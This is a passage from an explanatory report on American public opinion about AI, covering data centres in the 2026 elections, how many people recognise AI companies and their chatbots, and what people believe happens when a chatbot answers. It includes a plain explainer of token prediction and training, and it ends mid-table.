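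It is less clear whether this opposition decided anyone's vote for Congress. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes data centres as a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important issue. Figures from other surveys range from 3% to 57%, depending on the question. Most of these figures are from Lundry, and the NBC News figure for October is from Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

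| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TrueDot, October | How much did candidates' positions on data centres influence your vote? | 57% "a lot" or "some" |
| NBC News exit poll | Were AI and data centres a factor in your vote? | 56% crucial or major |
| TrueDot, October | Did candidates' positions influence your vote at all? | 33% yes |
| AP Voter Poll | Were AI data centres crucial? | About 25% |
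| TrueDot, October | What is the most important issue in your vote? | 3% data centres |
| NBC News, October | What is the most important issue facing the country? | 3% AI data centres |

The two questions about influence come from an experiment in which TrueDot, a polling firm, randomly split its sample of 1,952 registered voters. One half had to say how much the candidates' positions mattered, while the other half could first say that they didn't matter at all. That option alone lowered the share who reported an influence from 57% to 33%. OpenAI, which needs data centres, paid for the survey, so it had an interest in a low number. But a random split is hard to rig, and NBC's independent poll also got 3% on the top issue. If the NBC exit poll's question inflated its result as much as TrueDot's first question did, the true figure would be about a third of voters. A filter question can also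 make the result too low, because "no" is the quickest way to move on.

The exit polls are more useful for comparing issues. In NBC's poll, 90% of respondents called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement. Only 56% said the same of AI and data centres.

Reason argues that this was "the data center election after all", partly because nobody would have called data centres their top issue in 2024, so even 3% is a large rise. Lundry calls it an affordability election in which data centres were the part that voters could see. The evidence favours Lundry. CBS News reports that most self-identified Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mostly for Republican candidates. If the issue had mattered much to them, the party would have lost more of their votes, unless their own candidates also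 opposed data centres.

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had wanted the state to be a global centre for Google's AI data centres but paused their construction shortly before the election, according to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, also turned against data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Abbott still lost, and that Democrats who took hard-line stances on data centres also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia. An exit poll by Hart Research for the advocacy group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). But Democrats led on most issues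 that year, and Reason concedes that those who put data centres at the front of their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't.

It is even less clear that any of this makes AI itself salient. When TrueDot asked respondents what worried them about data centres, 23% chose higher electricity bills, 15% harms from AI, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water use. Most of these objections could also be made to an aluminium smelter. Attitudes to AI do play some part: in Navigator's December survey, people with a favourable view of AI supported a local data centre by 52% to 21%, a far wider margin than among voters overall. But the NBC question combined "AI and data centers", so its results group voters angry about electricity bills with voters who fear for their jobs. Data centres became a salient local issue in 2026, and this made AI slightly more salient, mostly because politicians had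 to talk about it.

The local votes also help to distinguish between the explanations. In a ballot measure, people can vote against a data centre without giving up other priorities, such as cheaper groceries, and the side favouring restrictions won almost everywhere. In the race for Congress, data centres had to compete with other issues and ranked far down the list. Making the harm visible and local was enough to reverse opinion within a year and a half, but no more than a few per cent of people considered data centres a top issue.

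### What a crisis could change

Yank-Jacobs fears it would take a crisis to make AI a priority. Jain compares AI with abortion. He says polls before 2022 gave little sign of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected abortion rights, would hurt Republicans, and that opinion collapsed only once it had happened. AP-NORC's polls support him, since the share of Americans naming abortion as a top problem rose.

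Pew's data suggest that the priority Americans gave abortion changed much more than their opinions about it. In January 2022, 40% agreed with the Democrats on abortion policy and 29% with the Republicans. In a survey that began three days after the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade that June, the figures were 43% and 29%. Most people already had a view on abortion and a party that shared it, and the ruling gave them a reason to act on that view. AI could become a priority in the same way, since so many people already worry about it.

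But conditions favored such a jump much more for abortion than they do for AI. Five months before the ruling, 44% of Americans strongly agreed with one party or the other on abortion, compared with 17% on AI now. The ruling was also a single event on a known date, with an obvious set of politicians to blame. An AI crisis might be as clear, for example if an AI system caused a long blackout. If AI instead removed jobs gradually over several years, many voters would see a weak economy and blame whoever was in office.

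Parties can take sides quickly, so the lack of a partisan divide on AI may not last. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers* describes a February 2026 Politico poll in which half of adults backed a plan to build more data centres, including 61% of Trump voters and 49% of Harris voters. Support was lower when the question tied the plan to Trump. By July, 53% of Harris voters and 33% of Trump voters opposed a data centre within three miles of their home, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. The questions differ, but a party gap on data centres seems to have opened within months, without any crisis.

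Polls are a weak guide to what voters would want after a crisis. The Argument's poll found support for a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) if AI caused the widespread problems people fear. But Jerusalem Demsas, the magazine's editor-in-chief, points out that respondents may be picturing payments of anything from $15,000 to $50,000 a year. Jain is also cautious about his own comparison and thinks it is too soon to know how the politics of AI will turn out.

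## How many people recognise the companies that build AI

About three-quarters of American voters say they have heard of OpenAI, about half have heard of Anthropic, and nearly all have heard of Google. These figures come from *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* by Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) of Caltech. YouGov surveyed 2,187 registered voters from its volunteer panel for the study between 13 and 20 March 2026. Respondents ticked the companies they had heard of on a list of ten real companies and an invented one, Moros, so the survey measures whether people recognise a name when they see it.

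| Company | Best-known AI product | Have heard of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Alexa | 96% |
| Google | Gemini | 96% |
| Apple, Meta and Microsoft | Siri, Meta AI and Copilot | at least 92% each |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | 74% |
| Nvidia | the chips that AI runs on | 54% |
| Anthropic | Claude | 47% |
| DeepSeek | a Chinese chatbot of the same name | 42% |
| xAI | Grok | 15% |
| Moros | none, as it doesn't exist | 1.8% |

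Google, Microsoft and Meta all build chatbots, so nearly every voter recognises some of the companies behind AI. Fewer recognise newer companies that do little besides AI, or Nvidia, which sells mostly to other businesses. But the survey didn't ask how people knew a name, so a voter who thinks of Google only as a search engine counts the same as one who knows that it makes Gemini.

### Differences between groups

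Recognition of the AI companies varies greatly by sex, party and education, while recognition of the five largest firms varies little. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

| Company | Men over women | Democrats over Republicans | Postgraduates over high school or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 25.5 | 7 | 25 |
| Anthropic | about 12 | 20 | 26 |
| OpenAI | 8.5 | 10 | 20 |
| DeepSeek | about 12 | 8 | about 12 |
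| xAI | about 12 | no substantial gap | about 12 |

Assuming half the sample were men, about two-thirds of men and two-fifths of women had heard of Nvidia. Many people know the company from graphics cards for video games or from news about its share price, and men probably follow both more closely. Roughly 21% of men and 9% of women had heard of xAI, a smaller gap in percentage points but a larger one in proportion.

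Anthropic has by far the largest party gap. The survey took place during a public dispute between the company and the Trump administration. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Department of War blacklisted it and signed a deal with OpenAI (Slingshot Strategies, *Americans on AI, in their own words*, 2026). Democrats may have paid more attention to a company that had fallen out with a Republican president. Education can't explain much of the gap, because even if the share of postgraduates were ten points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, it would add only two or three points.

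The smaller gaps between parties are less certain. If each party made up about a third of the sample, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to five points, or more after weighting. The 7-point gap for Nvidia and the 8-point gap for DeepSeek are therefore only just large enough to distinguish from chance.

Younger voters recognised the AI companies more often. Those aged 18 to 30 were 29 points ahead of those aged 65 and over for DeepSeek, and 13 points ahead for OpenAI. But the older group led by 8 to 14 points for the five largest firms. Some younger respondents probably hurried through the list and left boxes empty, since it is unlikely that around one in ten young American voters has never heard of Google or Amazon. If so, the survey understates what young people recognise, and the true age gap for DeepSeek is wider than 29 points.

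### Correcting for false claims

Moros was a decoy, and 1.8% of respondents ticked it. That is roughly how often people tick a name they don't know, so it can be used to estimate how many of the 47% who ticked Anthropic really recognised it.

Suppose that a share *r* of voters truly recognise a company and all of them tick it. The rest, 1 − *r*, don't know the company, but a fraction *f* of them tick it anyway. The share who tick it, *p*, is then

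$$p = r + (1-r)f$$

Solving for *r* gives

$$r = \frac{p-f}{1-f}$$

For Anthropic, *p* is 0.47 and *f* is 0.018, so true recognition is (0.47 − 0.018) / (1 − 0.018) = 0.460, or about 46%. The correction lowers Nvidia from 54% to 53%, DeepSeek from 42% to 41% and xAI from 15% to 13%.

This calculation assumes that people who don't know Anthropic are as likely to tick it as they are to tick Moros. They could well be more likely to tick Anthropic, because the name resembles words such as "philanthropic". Similarly, someone who has never heard of OpenAI may find the name familiar because it contains "AI". But only a large error would change the result much. Anthropic's true recognition would be as low as 40% only if about 12% of the people who don't know it ticked it, more than six times the rate for Moros. Even with a false-claim rate of 6%, as for Fizzypress in Mercer's test, the corrected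 figure is 44%.

The formula also assumes that people tick every company they know, which the results for Google and Amazon contradict. If every voter has heard of Google and 4% carelessly failed to tick it, a few voters who know Anthropic probably made the same mistake. Correcting for both false and missed ticks raises the estimate to 48%. The published 47% is therefore about right for this sample, and false claims are a minor problem.

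False answers matter more when a survey measures something rare. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, worked with the polling firm Ipsos to ask members of a probability panel which AI services they had used in the past week. The list included an invented service, Clarity AI. Epoch removed respondents who claimed to use or subscribe to it: 25 of about 2,000 in the first wave, 17 of about 2,000 in the second, and 1 of about 1,000 in the third. Of the remaining first-wave respondents, 3.0%, or about 60 people, had used Claude. If the 25 had stayed in and had all ticked Claude too, the figure would have been about 4%.

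### Chatbots and the companies that make them

More people know ChatGPT than know OpenAI. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June which AI tools or models they had heard of, and 90% ticked "ChatGPT (OpenAI)". The figures for the others were 83% for Google Gemini, 67% for Meta AI, 66% for Microsoft Copilot, 51% each for "Claude (Anthropic)" and "Grok (xAI / Elon Musk)", 31% for DeepSeek and 27% for Perplexity. 4% had heard of none of them.

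Anyone who knows either "Claude" or "Anthropic" can tick an option that contains both. The 51% is therefore the share who know at least one of the names, which is at least as high as the share who know the more familiar one. Surveys that asked about the names separately give an idea of how much this matters. Pink's *How the Consumer AI Landscape Is Shifting* reports May 2026 figures from Morning Consult, a market research company that tracks recognition of the chatbots.

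| Company and chatbot | Company (Alvarez and colleagues, March) | Chatbot (Pink, May) | Both in one option (Verasight, June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | 74% | about 85% | 90% |
| Anthropic, Claude | 47% | about 39% | 51% |
| xAI, Grok | 15% | about 38% | 51%, with Elon Musk |
| DeepSeek (one name) | 42% | about 30% | 31% |

The combined option has the highest figure in the first three rows. Recognition of DeepSeek, which has only one name, was nearly the same in the Verasight and Morning Consult polls. This suggests that the two samples are similar and that the extra names account for most of the other increases. The effect is strongest for Grok, whose option also named one of the most famous people in the world.

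The table also shows that recognition of DeepSeek was 11 or 12 points higher in Caltech's sample than in the other two. This is probably partly because Caltech surveyed only registered voters, who tend to follow the news more closely than other adults. Fading memory of DeepSeek after March probably does not explain the gap, since Morning Consult found that recognition had risen by five points since January. If Caltech's figure of 47% for Anthropic is also 12 points too high for adults in general, about 35% of adults recognise the company. In that case, it is unclear whether Anthropic is more familiar than Claude, which has 39% in the table.

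These numbers also give a rough estimate of how many people know both names. If 47% know Anthropic, 39% know Claude and 51% know at least one of the two, then 35% know both (47 + 39 − 51). If 35% know Anthropic instead, 23% know both. The same calculation gives 57% to 69% for OpenAI and ChatGPT. These estimates come from three different samples and don't show how many people know that the two names belong together. Someone can recognise "OpenAI" from the business news and "ChatGPT" from their children without connecting them. Neither Caltech nor Verasight asked respondents to match a chatbot to its maker, which would be the obvious way to find out.

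Naming both the product and its company changes what respondents know for the rest of a survey. Verasight's list appeared in its first question, so everyone who read it had been told who makes ChatGPT and Claude before answering later questions about OpenAI and Anthropic. A questionnaire in Epoch AI's *Polling the Public on AI Usage* also names both, with options such as "Claude - Anthropic's chatbot". This helps people identify the right product when a survey measures use, but it is less suitable for measuring what they knew beforehand.

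Most people who recognise Claude don't use it. Verasight found that, among people who had heard of at least one AI tool, 9% had used Claude in the past 30 days and 45% had used ChatGPT. That works out to about one in six of the people who recognised "Claude (Anthropic)" and about half of those who recognised "ChatGPT (OpenAI)". In a February Pew Research Center survey, 6% of respondents said they ever used Claude.

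### Executives

Verasight asked 2,000 American adults between 21 and 23 April 2026 for their opinion of several technology executives. Half chose the answer "not familiar with this person" for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive (Verasight, *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is*, 2026), compared with 45% for Jensen Huang of Nvidia (Verasight, *Many Americans don't know who Jensen Huang is*, 2026) and 31% for Sam Altman of OpenAI (Verasight, *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is*, 2026).

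Respondents who didn't call themselves unfamiliar with these men did not necessarily know them. For each man, their share is very close to the share of voters in the Caltech survey who recognised his company.

| Executive and company | Did not say they were unfamiliar with the executive | Have heard of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 69% | 74% |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | 55% | 54% |
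| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 50% | 47% |

Fewer Americans probably know Amodei than know Anthropic, since news reports about the company don't always mention him. The survey's wording likely inflated his recognition figure. Verasight listed him as "Dario Amodei (Anthropic)", so respondents who knew only the company could still give an opinion. About a quarter of the sample also chose "neither favorable nor unfavorable" for each of the three men, which is an easy answer for someone who doesn't want to admit they have never heard of a person. The share who would recognise Amodei's name alone is probably well below 50%.

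### The rise in Anthropic's recognition

Few people had heard of Anthropic or Claude before 2026. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025* found that in spring 2024, about a year after Claude's release, an average of 3% of people in six countries, including the United States, said they had heard of Claude. By summer 2025 the average was 7%, and the American figure was 13%. The report concludes that Perplexity and Anthropic "barely seem to register" with large parts of the public. ChatGPT became familiar much faster. In July 2023, less than eight months after its release, 27% of Americans told Pew they had heard nothing about it, so nearly three-quarters had heard something.

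Caliber, a company that tracks corporate reputations, surveyed 1,177 Americans in September 2025 and asked about chatbots and companies separately. Caliber's *Few People Trust AI* reports that 83% had heard of ChatGPT and 21% of Claude. Only a quarter were familiar with OpenAI, and hardly anyone knew Anthropic or several other companies. These figures exaggerate how much better known ChatGPT was than OpenAI, because Caliber treats familiarity as a stricter measure than having heard of a name.

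| Date | Source | Respondents | Name | Have heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Reuters Institute | US adults | Claude | 13% |
| September 2025 | Caliber | US adults aged 18 to 75 | Claude | 21% |
| January 2026 | Pink | US adults | Claude | about 27% |
| March 2026 | Alvarez and colleagues | US registered voters | Anthropic | 47% |
| May 2026 | Pink | US adults | Claude | about 39% |
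| June 2026 | Verasight | US adults | Claude (Anthropic) | 51% |

Between a third and a half of American adults now recognise Anthropic or its chatbot when they see the name on a list, whereas few used to. The table makes the rise look smoother and steeper than it was, because the pollsters used different samples and asked about different names. The two Morning Consult surveys are the best evidence because they come from a single series, and they show a rise of about 13 points in four months.

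The level of recognition is less certain than the trend. Morning Consult's *Why Consumer AI's Adoption Story Has Outrun Its Reputation* reports a separate survey from May 2026 in which 32% had heard of Claude and 72% of ChatGPT, compared with about 39% and 85% in Pink's memo. The separate survey had 302 respondents, so each figure has a margin of error of about five points before weighting. That might just explain the gap of about seven points for Claude, but not the gap of about 13 points for ChatGPT. The sample or the question must also have differed, even though the same company ran both surveys.

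News coverage probably drove much of the rise. Recognition of Claude rose by 22 points among people aged 65 and over, by 15 points among those aged 45 to 64 and by only 8 points among those aged 18 to 34, according to Pink. Only about 3% of the oldest group actively used Claude, so few of them can have learned the name by using it. The most obvious source of the coverage is the dispute with the administration, which was in the news during these months. It concerned the military and surveillance, and news about those subjects reaches people with no interest in chatbots. The dispute would also help explain why so many voters recognised the company's name in March, when hardly any had in September. Advertising may have contributed as well.

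People can recognise an AI company's name without following the news about it. In June, Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine if one of the company's models was safe, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

Use may explain more of the rise among the well-off and well-educated. Between the two Morning Consult surveys, active use of Claude rose from 8.5% to 17.1% among people earning at least $100,000 a year and from 7.3% to 15.0% among postgraduates. People in both groups also talk to colleagues who use AI, so they can learn a name without news coverage.

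YouGov's *U.S. AI brand rankings 2026* (2026) gives an even higher figure. Between February and July, 59.3% of its respondents had heard of Claude and 94.3% of ChatGPT. But YouGov counted only people who had used generative AI in the past 30 days, who know more chatbots than other people do. The figure is therefore a reasonable guide to what AI users recognise, but far too high for the whole population.

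### Other countries

Claude was even less familiar outside the United States in 2025, while recognition of ChatGPT hardly varied between countries. In June and July, YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries for the Reuters Institute and asked which of 13 AI chatbots or tools they had heard of.

| | US | UK | France | Denmark | Japan | Argentina |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 73% | 73% | 77% | 79% | 70% | 68% |
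| Google Gemini | 59% | 53% | 49% | 36% | 46% | 54% |
| DeepSeek | 27% | 23% | 12% | 24% | 21% | 11% |
| Claude | 13% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Mistral | 3% | 3% | 10% | 4% | 3% | 1% |

Mistral is a French company, but only 10% of people in France recognised it. Being in its home country seems to help a small AI company a little, but less than belonging to a large technology company does. Meta AI, which Meta builds into WhatsApp and Instagram, was recognised by 63% of people in Argentina, where three-quarters use WhatsApp, and by 22% in Japan. DeepSeek, by contrast, became better known than Claude in all six countries within months of the news coverage of its R1 model in January 2025. The Reuters Institute treats differences of two points or less as too small to interpret, so Britain's 8% for Claude isn't meaningfully higher than the 6% in the last four countries.

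Recognition has since risen in Britain too. YouGov's *UK AI brand rankings 2026* (2026) reports that 36.6% of British AI users had heard of Claude and 92.7% had heard of ChatGPT between March and July 2026. The share of all British adults who have heard of Claude is presumably lower. British AI users are almost as likely as American ones to know ChatGPT, but 23 percentage points less likely to know Claude. News about Anthropic's dispute with the US government may have had less reach in Britain, though Claude was already better known in the United States the year before.

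### Naming companies without a list

All the figures so far come from polls that showed people a name. Far fewer people could almost certainly name a company that builds AI without prompting, but none of these pollsters asked them to.

The closest measure of recognition is the first stage of the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of corporate reputations. Between 15 and 22 December 2025, 6,226 Americans each named the two companies they thought had the best reputation and the two they thought had the worst (The Harris Poll, 2026). The pollsters used these answers to find the 100 "most visible" companies. They counted any mention of a brand towards its owner, so anyone who wrote "Claude" helped Anthropic make the list (Axios, 2026).

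The Washington Times (2026) reports that Anthropic made the list for the first time in 2026. OpenAI was already on it in 2024. At least some Americans therefore named Anthropic or Claude without prompting before the dispute over military use made headlines.

The number who did so may have been very small. The 6,226 respondents could give at most about 24,900 answers, and famous companies such as Amazon and Walmart surely took a large share. A company near the bottom might have needed only a few dozen mentions to make the list, equivalent to well under 1% of respondents. The question also asked for the best and worst reputations, so people who knew Anthropic but had no strong opinion of it had no reason to mention it. Axios (2026) reports that Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th in the final ranking, but those positions reflect how highly people who know the companies rate them, so they can't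 show that Anthropic is better known than OpenAI.

Slingshot surveyed 1,087 adults between 23 March and 3 April 2026, and they answered aloud into a microphone. One question asked whether they had strong feelings about xAI, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir, Anthropic or Google. Most had little to say because they didn't know enough about the companies to tell them apart, even though the question named a product for each one except Palantir.

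## What people think happens when a chatbot answers a question

People can recognise the name ChatGPT, and even use it every day, without knowing how it produces an answer. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the pollster Tavern Research tested what 2,301 American adults knew about this. Searchlight's report, *Americans have mixed views of AI and an appetite for regulation*, focuses on attitudes, but both organisations also released the full data. In *How do people think AI works?* (2026), Punya Mishra, an education researcher at Arizona State University, uses the data to work out how much people know, and gives the results of a question about what AI is doing when it responds to a prompt, the text that a user types in.

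| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| "Looking up the exact answer in a database" | 45% |
| "Guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned" | 28% |
| Following "a script of prewritten responses" | 21% |
| A human in the background writes each answer | 6% |

Guessing words is the accurate answer, so 72% got the question wrong. The margin of error is 3.2 points.

The four shares add up to 100%, so people who had no idea apparently had to choose an answer anyway. Most people can't have been guessing blindly, even though the accurate answer's 28% is close to the 25% that each answer would get if everyone guessed, because far more than 6% would then have picked the human writer. A quarter of those who guessed would have picked the human writer, so at most 24% of respondents were guessing, and they added at most six points to any answer. At least 39% therefore had some reason to choose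 the database, and at least 22% had some reason to choose the accurate answer.

The reason may only have been that a database sounds like something a computer would use. When Pew asked a similar question in May 2023 and offered "not sure" as an answer, 53% chose it (Sidoti and Vogels, 2023, *What Americans Know About AI, Cybersecurity and Big Tech*). Another 32% answered correctly and 15% incorrectly. Many of the 45% in the Searchlight survey would probably also have chosen "not sure" if they could. Pew's 32% may be too high, because the correct answer mentioned word patterns learned from "text pulled from the internet", which would also appeal to someone who thinks a chatbot searches the internet.

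### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model produces a reply one small piece at a time. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the four steps in this process.

1. The software splits the text into tokens, which are short words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has its own way of splitting. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum".
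2. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of calculation. Each layer adjusts a token's numbers, partly by using the numbers of the tokens before it.
3. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities.
4. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when it picks a token that marks the end of the reply.

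Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and only three tokens can come next. If token *i* has the score *s*, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

*T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the software favours high scores. The scores in this table are invented.

| Next token | Score | Probability at *T* = 0.5 | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 2 |
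|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 5 | 87.9% | 70.5% | 54.7% |
| Sydney | 4 | 11.9% | 25.9% | 33.1% |
| Melbourne | 2 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 12.2% |

At a temperature of 1, about 26 in 100 people who asked would get "Sydney". Some systems always pick the most probable token, so everyone who asked them would get "Canberra". A current chatbot would give Canberra a far higher score than this, but the scores could easily be this close for a question about a little-known town.

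The chosen token affects everything after it. A full stop is likely after "Canberra", but after "Sydney" the model may add a clause about the opera house, because sentences about Sydney often continue that way. This true detail makes the mistake more convincing.

Because the software makes a new choice for every token, the same question can produce different replies. Even if the software had a 99% chance of choosing the most probable token at each step, it would do so at every step in only 37% of 100-token replies (0.99 to the power of 100). Many users don't expect this. For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues watched 20 students use Microsoft's Copilot and then interviewed them. The students commonly believed that the same question would get the same answer later, as long as Copilot's sources hadn't changed.

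The probabilities come from training. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes how developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. At each point, the training software compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next and computes a penalty:

$$\text{penalty} = -\ln p$$

Here *p* is the probability the model gave the actual token. If the text continues with "Canberra", the penalty is 0.35 if the model gave it 70.5%, and 4.6 if the model gave it 1%. The software then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its calculations, to reduce the penalty. It repeats this across the whole collection, without anyone entering the capital of Australia as a fact.

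A model that has had only this training continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. It may follow one question with another, as in an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions with good responses. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge which replies are better and developers adjust the weights so that the model produces more of the kind people prefer. Lin points out that this method changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, and that many people wrongly think of it as a removable filter over a neutral model. After training, the weights stay fixed while people use the chatbot.

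### Why false answers can be fluent

The first stage of training rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, whether or not it was true. It also teaches the form of an answer much more thoroughly than many of the facts. A model can learn from thousands of examples what a legal citation looks like, but a particular case may have appeared in its training text once or never. If a user asks for a precedent, the most probable tokens may form a plausible citation to a case that doesn't exist. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) recounts that in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and the judge found invented citations and quotations in the resulting brief.

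People call such a false statement a hallucination. *Hallucinating with AI* describes the objection that a hallucination is a false perception and a language model perceives nothing. Some critics prefer "bullshit", meaning speech produced without regard for the truth. The paper also points out that text predictors do not assess whether their output is true. This fairly describes the basic mechanism, but developers can reduce false statements by rewarding correct answers and admissions of ignorance in later training. Later training can also make false statements more common if the people who judge replies prefer confident ones and don't check them.

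A chatbot's stated confidence can be as wrong as the rest of its answer. Lincroft and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "I am 99% sure" before placing the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model generated the "99%" in the same way as the other words. This figure is separate from the probabilities in step 3, which users normally don't see.

### When a chatbot does look things up

The database answer is partly right for the many chatbots that now search the web or a company's documents before they reply. In a survey by Ipsos (2026) with Epoch AI, 48% of 1,032 AI users said they had used an AI to search the web. The true share is probably higher, because some chatbots search without being asked and users may not notice.

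When a chatbot searches, the model typically writes a query, other software runs it, and the results go into the text the model uses to produce its reply. This often makes answers more accurate. Lin cites FreshQA, a test of questions about current facts, on which adding search results improved the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 by 33% to 49%.

Most of the students in Seymour and colleagues' study pictured Copilot as a search engine that summarises its results. The researchers call this surprisingly close to how Copilot works, since it bases its replies on a Microsoft Bing search. The students had good reason to think this, because Copilot displays messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho" while it works.

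But even then the model generates the reply token by token, and the reply can differ from its sources. When one student asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, Copilot gave plausible health warnings but cited a website about "Sage & Thyme", a training course in how to talk to people in distress. A program that looked up an exact answer could also have found the wrong page, but its answer would have been about the course.

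A chatbot's memory feature also retrieves information. It can store notes or past conversations and add them to the prompt, as Lin explains, so the chatbot can appear to have learned about a user although its weights haven't changed. Companies may also keep conversations and use them to train a later model. Many older customer-service chatbots do follow a script of prewritten responses, and some of the 21% who chose that answer may have been thinking of those.

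Web searches probably don't explain much of the 45%, though. Among regular chatbot users in the Searchlight survey, 44% chose the database, almost the same as among all adults. If people chose it because they had seen a chatbot search the web, users should have chosen it more often than people who had never opened one. But the two groups may have had different reasons, with users thinking of web searches and everyone else of Google.

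Even without a search, a model can reproduce memorised text, especially famous passages and standard phrases. It uses the same steps to do this, with the probability of each correct token close to 100%. Lin describes the weights as a compressed, incomplete version of the training text, and most replies recombine patterns from many sources instead of copying one.

Models also contain something like facts, as Lincroft and colleagues demonstrate with activation patching. A model completes a sentence about the Colosseum with "Rome" and one about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". If the researchers copy the model's internal numbers from one point in the Eiffel Tower sentence to the matching point in the Colosseum sentence, the model completes the Colosseum sentence with "Paris". The copied numbers must therefore carry information about the location. The idea that "the model has stored facts" is closer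 to the truth than it sounds, although the model isn't an ordinary database with entries that someone can open and correct.

A good survey question would rule out these cases. Lincroft and colleagues do this in a quiz they wrote for people without a background in AI, where some questions specify a chatbot that "cannot search the web or use other lookup tools". One of those questions still seems too strict, because it asks what the model did when it gave a correct answer and marks "applying stored facts and rules it memorized during training" as wrong. Someone who knows about activation patching could reasonably choose that answer.

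### What "predicting the next word" leaves out

The accurate answer in the Searchlight survey describes how a model produces a reply but doesn't explain why one token gets a higher probability than another. For example, a model that gives "408" a high probability after "17 × 24 =" must either have seen that calculation in training or do something that amounts to multiplication.

This matters more for models that reason at length. They write out long working before the final answer, and each part becomes input for what follows. A model can write an intermediate result, use it later, and correct it if it doesn't fit. Developers also train these models by rewarding final answers that pass a check, such as a correct solution to a maths problem or a program that runs. So "patterns it learned" includes methods that led to correct results as well as patterns in what people have written.

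Lin argues that "just next-token prediction" is true of the model but misleading about the product built around it. Software can treat some of the model's output as commands, run them, and add the results to the prompt. GeneGPT, a system that connects a language model to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genetics test, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose solutions and a separate program to test them, matched the best known solutions to most of 67 mathematical problems and improved on several others.

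"Guessing what words should come next" correctly describes the last step, but it is a poor basis for predicting what a chatbot can or can't do. The word "guessing" may also put off some well-informed people, such as a programmer who watches a model test its own code and fix the errors. But there are too few such people to account for much of the 72% who chose another answer, and none of the other three answers is more accurate for a chatbot that answers without searching.

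### Other tests of what people know

The Searchlight survey had three more questions about chatbots, and people did much better on what a chatbot is for than on how it works.

| Question | Correct answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| What do chatbots do? | 86%: write and answer questions with text | 5% play video games, 5% control robots, 4% manage spreadsheets |
| How does AI learn to write? | 39%: it read huge amounts of text | 33% programmers wrote rules, 23% people typed in answers to millions of questions |
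| What is a hallucination? | 51%: the AI makes something up | 21% it creates images in its mind, 18% too many questions overwhelm it |

The 23% who thought that people typed in answers were partly right. People do write example answers for the later stages of training, but they don't write millions of them for the model to repeat.

The last question tests whether people know what "hallucination" means, so it doesn't support Mishra's conclusion that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up. Someone who has caught ChatGPT inventing a book title may never have heard the term, and "creates images in its mind" is a sensible guess at its meaning. People who do know the term can still fail to expect a false answer to their own question. The 51% is a fair estimate of how many people know the term, though some of them may have guessed.

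On 7 April, a YouGov survey (2026) found that 34% of Americans knew what "LLM" stands for (large language model). This question has the same limitation, because someone can understand how ChatGPT works without knowing the abbreviation, or know it without understanding how ChatGPT works.

Scores on these tests vary a lot with education. Mishra reports that college graduates did better than people without degrees on the questions about training and hallucinations, and that white-collar workers knew more about hallucinations than blue-collar and service workers. White-collar workers may know more because they are more likely to have a degree, or because they hear the word "hallucination" at work. Sidoti and Vogels give figures for Pew's 2023 question.

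| Group | Knew how language models create responses |
|---|---|
| College graduates | 49% |
| High school or less | 17% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 45% |
| Aged 65 and over | 15% |
| Men | 41% |
| Women | 23% |

Some of these gaps may reflect willingness to answer more than knowledge. If men are less inclined than women to choose "not sure", more of them will guess correctly. Many other facts about technology were better known in the same survey. For example, 80% knew that Elon Musk was running Tesla and Twitter.

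People give vaguer answers when they have to explain the process themselves. For *A Survey of AI Misconception and Adoption Among Indonesian K-12 Teachers*, Aji, Amriani and colleagues (2026) asked 132 schoolteachers between September and November 2025 to explain what ChatGPT does between receiving an instruction and answering it. They excluded two people whose responses appeared to be AI-generated and used a language model to help sort the rest into four groups.

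| Type of explanation | Share |
|---|---|
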